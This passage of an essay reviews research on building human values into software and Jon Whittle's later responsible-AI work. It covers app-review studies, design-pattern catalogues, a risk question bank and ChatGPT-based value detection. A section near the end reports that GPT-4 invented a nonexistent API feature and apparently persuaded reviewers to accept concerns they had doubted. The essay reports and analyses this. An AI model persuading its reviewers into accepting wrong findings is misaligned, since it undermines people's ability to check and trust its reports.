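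Newer language models may remove some of the technical limits. In *Venturing ChatGPT's lens to explore human values in software artifacts* (2025), Mougouei, Rafi and colleagues, including Nurwidyantoro, used ChatGPT to look for values in mobile APIs, the interfaces through which apps use a phone's functions. In a later study of 1,200 Android and iOS APIs, Mougouei and colleagues combined ChatGPT's reasoning with human assessment to describe the conditions under which a violation might arise. Developers can check such explanations, which they could not do with the label "Values" alone.

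### Complaints from users

App reviews come from a wider public than issue lists do. In 2021, Humphrey Obie, Hussain, Whittle and colleagues analysed 22,119 of them with a program that used a dictionary of terms to detect complaints about values. Krishtul and colleagues report that 26.5% of the reviews contained what users saw as a violation of a value, most often benevolence or self-direction and least often conformity or tradition. The team also linked some violations to particular app features and recommended reviews as a source of requirements, according to Monash University's *Values-oriented defect fixing for mobile software*. The method helps with measurement and starts from people who have used the product. But reviewers are not a representative sample of users, and a low count for tradition could mean either that apps respect it or that people seldom mention it in reviews. Benevolence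 also includes being "helpful" and "responsible", so an ordinary complaint about poor support might count as a violation. The study shows that researchers can find many complaints about values. To show that software had improved, a team would have to act on the complaints and then see fewer of them.

Krishtul and colleagues, working without Whittle, looked for similar complaints among programmers. They read 2,000 comments on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and judged that 315 accused a post of violating a value. One commenter objected that spammers could use a proposed piece of code to email GitHub's users. The researchers classed this as a violation of pleasure, because spam annoys people. Another reader could as easily have chosen privacy, so the totals for individual values depend a good deal on who classifies the comments. Programmers seem to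 have treated these objections lightly, since about three quarters of the criticised posts received no negative votes.

### Fifty-one proposed solutions

In *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021), Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, with Whittle as last author, collected 51 papers published between 2005 and 2020, each proposing one way to build values into software. They searched Google Scholar for "human values" and "software", checked the titles of the first 1,000 of almost 60,000 results, and narrowed these to 46 papers by reading abstracts and then full texts. They found the other five in the reference lists of those papers.

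Most of the solutions help at the beginning of a project. Shahin and colleagues count 31 that capture values from stakeholders or other sources, usually through interviews and surveys, although their detailed discussion lists only 24. Few solutions cover implementation or testing, and only 14 of the 51 include a tool that automates any of the work. Hussain and colleagues likewise found that organisations paid less attention to values after the early stages. Engineers may stop considering values later in a project partly because researchers have given them few solutions for those stages.

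The evidence for the solutions is also thin. Shahin and colleagues class 29 as proposals without solid validation, usually supported by an argument or a small example. Researchers had studied another 13 more carefully but outside industrial use, and examined six in practice. The remaining three papers were a philosophical argument, an opinion piece and an experience report.

The survey's exclusion rules probably exaggerate the gap in the later stages. Shahin and colleagues left out most work on fairness in machine learning, as well as technical solutions for privacy and security, which they said other reviews cover. Those are the values for which engineers have the most tools that work on finished code. The survey therefore describes methods for the other values, or for values in general, and does so convincingly. It touches on all three of the roadmap's obstacles and shows that researchers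 had concentrated on naming and collecting values, with little proof that software improved as a result.

The group's main method for requirements, Continual Values Assessment, is among the 29 proposals. Perera, Mussbacher and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Human Value Analysis in Software Development*, based it on goal models, diagrams that engineers use to show which features help or hinder which aims. A team records stakeholders' values in its personas and in a short statement of intended values, which is similar to the values portrait. It then evaluates how the existing features affect those values and uses the results to decide what to add. *Human Values in Mobile App Development* (2021) describes the purpose as integrating, tracing and evaluating values throughout development, so the method covers both design and measurement. However, the team evaluates its own model of the software,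 and a feature that looks good in the model can disappoint the people who use it. Perera went on to ask what difference it makes to consider values explicitly, first with Hoda and colleagues in *The Impact of Considering Human Values during Requirements Engineering Activities* (2021), and then in a thesis, *Operationalizing Human Values in Requirements Engineering* (2022), which examines the effect on software design. That is a better question than whether engineers can list values, but showing that the design changes doesn't establish that the software improves.

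Conflicts between values remained the least developed part of the field. Shahin and colleagues found eight solutions that detect or resolve conflicts or violations, but only two help resolve them. One of the two recommends deciding explicitly which values outweigh the others, but this restates the problem. Later work has made conflicts easier to see. *HM-Req* (2026) presents a structured language for requirements about monitoring people in systems that combine software with physical machinery. It links each requirement to Schwartz's values and calculates a conflict score. The language could fully express about 79% of the requirements in real-world datasets and partly express another 18%. These figures evaluate the notation, not the systems. A score might show that a factory's safety camera threatens workers' privacy, but the managers and workers would still have to decide whether to install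 it.

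## From software values to responsible AI, 2020 to 2026

Whittle became director of Data61 on 27 July 2020. In an interview CSIRO published that May (Donnellan, 2020), he said he had recently become interested in how to "engineer values and ethics into software products" by changing the way developers work. Asked what he had learned at Lancaster, he said that involving people in design empowers them and can matter as much as the product.

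At Data61 his subject became responsible AI, the practice of building and governing AI systems so that they meet stated ethical principles. He says in Melbourne Business School's 2026 podcast *In Business with AI* that he started on this about six years earlier, which was roughly when he moved. Several of the Monash researchers, including Perera, Hussain and Shams, later published from Data61 too. Some of the old arguments reappear in the new papers, such as that agile methods neglect ethics and that ethical problems cut across many parts of a system.

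The Monash group had started from Schwartz's list of values and, in its project methods, asked stakeholders which values mattered to them. The Data61 team instead started from Australia's AI ethics principles, eight short statements the government had already published.

### The Pattern Catalogue

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, argue that principles alone give practitioners little more than "truisms", while technical research concentrates on the few principles that suit mathematical treatment, such as fairness and privacy. They wanted to fill the gap with design patterns. The Monash group had hoped to label such patterns with values. Whittle is the fourth of the six authors, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published the final version in 2024.

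The team searched five academic databases and the first ten pages of Google results for material up to July 2022. They excluded anything that discussed only high-level principles or only algorithms, which left 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. They described each recurring solution under seven headings: context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. They did not include the heading for values that the Monash group had proposed, but they covered some effects on values under "drawbacks". In the entry on accountability contracts, for instance, they wrote that these contracts keep developers thinking about ethics but may cause stress.

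*Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023) applies the catalogue to one industry. It reports 63 patterns, of which 24 are for governance (such as an ethics committee), 17 for the development process and 22 for the product itself.

Training an AI model usually means collecting people's data in one place, which puts their privacy at risk. Lu and colleagues found several papers that used federated learning to avoid this, and turned the technique into a product pattern for privacy, the "federated learner". Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, which a central server combines. If Clasp had used such a model to predict anxiety, the logs could have stayed on users' phones. The pattern protects privacy in the sense of keeping data secure, but does not by itself give users a say in whether they contribute to the model.

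The paper has no evaluation section, so the evidence for each pattern is mainly its known uses, which show that somebody has adopted a practice but not that it worked. For example, Lu and colleagues write that a diverse team can "effectively eliminate bias", then cite a diversity report from Google and similar efforts at Microsoft and Meta, none of which shows that any company's AI systems became fairer. They are more careful elsewhere, warning that people can forge certificates of responsible AI and that ethical risk assessment is often a one-off exercise that depends on subjective judgement.

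### The Question Bank

The team next produced its own risk assessment tool. *QB4AIRA* (2023) presented a first version, and *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), with Whittle as last author, presented a fuller one. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the final paper in 2026.

The researchers reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and chose five: those of the US standards institute NIST, the European Union, Canada, the Australian state of New South Wales, and Microsoft. They extracted 382 questions and merged similar ones, leaving 293. After trying these out, they revised the set and compared it with the EU's AI Act, which led them to add 10 questions, and with an international standard for managing AI, which led them to add 22. The final bank has 245 questions.

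| Principle | Categories | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 3 | 14 |
| Human-centred values | 3 | 17 |
| Fairness | 2 | 32 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 47 |
| Reliability and safety | 5 | 42 |
| Transparency and explainability | 3 | 32 |
| Contestability | 2 | 4 |
| Accountability | 5 | 57 |

The distribution of questions partly reflects the frameworks they came from. Accountability, which concerns an organisation's own procedures, has 57 questions, while contestability, which means that people can challenge an AI system's decision, has four.

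Each question has a stage of development at which a team should ask it and a level: 1 for executives, 2 for managers and 3 for the people building the system. For transparency, an executive might ask, "Does the outcome result in something that all users can understand?" A manager would ask whether the team designed the system "with interpretability in mind from the start". A developer would ask whether the team had looked for the "simplest and most interpretable model possible".

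Lee and colleagues say the lower-level answers together give a "crude metric" for the higher-level question. It is crude because a team could choose the simplest model available and still produce a result that confuses a loan applicant. To answer the executive's question properly, someone would have to show the output to users. The Monash roadmap had the same measurement problem.

Lee and colleagues also recognise that yes/no questions encourage box-ticking, and they want teams to back their answers with evidence. They first tried the question bank in 2023, when they interviewed the teams of eight AI projects for an hour and a half each. They chose three to five questions per principle, so no team faced more than 40. They then used the bank in a project on assessing companies for investors, which covered 28 companies that use or develop AI. For that project they chose 5 to 10 questions for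 the interviews and 42 for a more detailed assessment.

These trials tested whether the bank was feasible to use, and the feedback led to changes such as linking questions to stages of development. The trials were not designed to test whether teams that use the bank build safer or fairer systems, which would require a comparison with similar projects that did not use it.

### Published principles or the people affected

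Starting from published principles gives a team a view on which values should come first, which Schwartz's list cannot provide. The AI principles are already a moral choice, and a company can't satisfy the fairness principle by saying that it values market share more. The principles also protect people whom the developers will never meet. Lu and colleagues distinguish the loan officer who uses an AI system from the applicant it affects, and a team that worked only from its users' values could easily forget the applicant. Regulators can also check many companies against the same principles.

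The drawback is that most of Schwartz's values are no longer explicit. "Human-centred values" is now one of eight principles, and its 17 questions concern human rights, human oversight and the division of work between people and machines. Pleasure and tradition have no obvious place. The Clasp users' fear of embarrassment might fit under privacy, but a reader of the privacy principle would not have guessed it.

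The people affected still have a role. Twelve of the fairness questions are about who they are and how the system affects them, and one of the patterns is to involve stakeholders throughout a project. But somebody else has already chosen the principles, so the team mostly asks how to meet them. This is quite different from what Whittle said he had learned at Lancaster.

Shams, Shahin and colleagues, including Whittle, continued the Monash approach in *Strategies to Embed Human Values in Mobile Apps* (2025). They interviewed 13 app practitioners and held four focus groups with 20 women farmers in Bangladesh. Two of the 22 values that the farmers expected in their apps, accuracy and accessibility, are not on Schwartz's list, but the AI principles of reliability and fairness would probably have covered both. Pleasure, which existing apps neglected, is a better example of what consultation may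 add, since only the farmers were likely to bring it up.

The study also identifies 14 strategies for building the farmers' values into apps. These include using human-centred methods to find out what the values are and giving a person or team responsibility for them, a role much like Lancaster's critical friend. Interviews and focus groups can show which strategies people consider promising, but not whether an app that followed them would serve farmers better. The study has a 2025 conference date, but *Human Values in Mobile App Development* had already reported the same interviews and focus groups in 2021.

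A team could treat the published principles as a minimum and then ask the people affected what else matters. This would not settle conflicts, however. Lee and colleagues point out that improving a system by one measure of fairness can make it worse by another, or undermine a different principle.

### Looking for values with ChatGPT

Other researchers from the Monash programme continued trying to detect values automatically, without Whittle. In their 2025 study of mobile APIs, Mougouei and colleagues first had two software experts label 50 APIs by hand. Before the experts discussed their answers, their agreement was a kappa of only 0.33. Mougouei and colleagues argue that the much higher agreement figures in earlier work, including Perera and colleagues' count of research papers, hide how subjective such judgements are. The tasks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable,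 but the low kappa supports their point.

The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 the documentation of 3,000 APIs and asked it to name up to three values that each one supported, with reasons. It returned about 9,000 labels, which means it named three values for nearly every API and makes the totals hard to take at face value. The model labelled 46% of the APIs as supporting universalism, mostly by protecting the environment. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In the pilot, ChatGPT rejected nearly all the APIs when the researchers stressed that an API must be "directly aligned" with a value.

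Six authors checked a tenth of the labels. They could ask ChatGPT to clarify any label they doubted, and then debate it. They endorsed 75% of the labels, but a 2026 follow-up gives reason to be wary of that figure.

In the follow-up, Mougouei and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for ways APIs might harm users' values. Reviewers endorsed 82% of its findings after similar exchanges. Two raters then examined 42 of the APIs without seeing the model's explanations and agreed on 21 concerns. The model had found 52% of these concerns, and 68% of its findings matched the raters' list. In one mistake from the wider study, the model was given documentation for a basic login error, described a nonexistent feature for managing personal data, and flagged that feature for exposing users.

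The researchers suspect that ChatGPT persuaded reviewers to accept concerns they had first questioned. In a later check, 78% of the concerns that reviewers had accepted immediately proved valid, compared with 68% of those they had accepted after a clarification or debate. Persuasion is a plausible explanation, but people are also more likely to query doubtful concerns, so some of the gap would probably have appeared anyway. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. If they are also more persuasive, the remaining mistakes would be harder to notice, so it seems wise for reviewers to write down their own judgement before reading the model's.

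The research may next turn to software written by AI. Nurwidyantoro's current project page at Universitas Gadjah Mada, *Human Values in Software Artifacts*, lists guidelines for embedding values in "AI-driven development" as future work. Whittle's own work on AI agents has followed the Data61 approach. Melbourne Business School's page *Jon Whittle* lists him as a co-author of a 2025 catalogue of design patterns for building agents.

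### After CSIRO

Whittle left CSIRO on 14 November 2025, amid job cuts. Information Age reported that Data61 had recently lost around 20% of its staff and that a union described it as "gutted". An email to staff credited Whittle with leading the creation of Australia's National AI Centre and building the country's largest responsible AI team. Liming Zhu, a co-author of the Pattern Catalogue and the Question Bank, took over as acting director. In May 2026 CSIRO (2026) announced that it would combine Data61 with its manufacturing unit as CSIRO Technology and gradually retire the Data61 name.

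Whittle is now a professorial fellow at Melbourne Business School, where he teaches executives and MBA students. His two books on AI are *Responsible AI* (2023), a guide to building trustworthy systems written with three of his Pattern Catalogue co-authors, and *AI for Business* (January 2026), which he wrote alone for managers. Books+Publishing quotes his line that "AI is not magic. It's just maths" in its review of the second book. He makes a similar point in the podcast, where he objects to the name "artificial intelligence" because it encourages people to think of statistical pattern matching as human. If he is right, the values in an AI system have to come from the people who build and use it.

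In the podcast Whittle says little about values by name and talks instead about purpose. He tells companies to ask why they exist, what is holding them back and whether AI can help. Like values-first software engineering, this advice puts aims before technology, but the aims are the organisation's own. He places ethics under the "bigger picture", which is the last of four things he thinks leaders should understand and also the title of a late part of the book.

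He also complains that there is now "too much guidance" on responsible AI, including 63 patterns and 245 questions that he helped to write. He suggests working with AI as a partner rather than surrendering to it, and reserving human oversight for riskier decisions. Citing research from Stanford, he says companies should let AI make about 80% of decisions and refer the other 20% to people.

That rule works only if somebody can tell which decisions are risky. Amazon's choice of delivery postcodes, for example, would have looked like routine logistics. A company that follows Whittle's advice still needs a way to notice whose values a decision affects, which his earlier research tried to provide.

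Whittle gives the example of Abby, a talking robot in Australian care homes. One resident wanted to discuss Star Wars so constantly that staff avoided him, but the robot could talk about it all day. Whittle presents this as a success, and it may have been one, but in his account nobody asks the man whether he wanted a better-informed listener or more time with other people.
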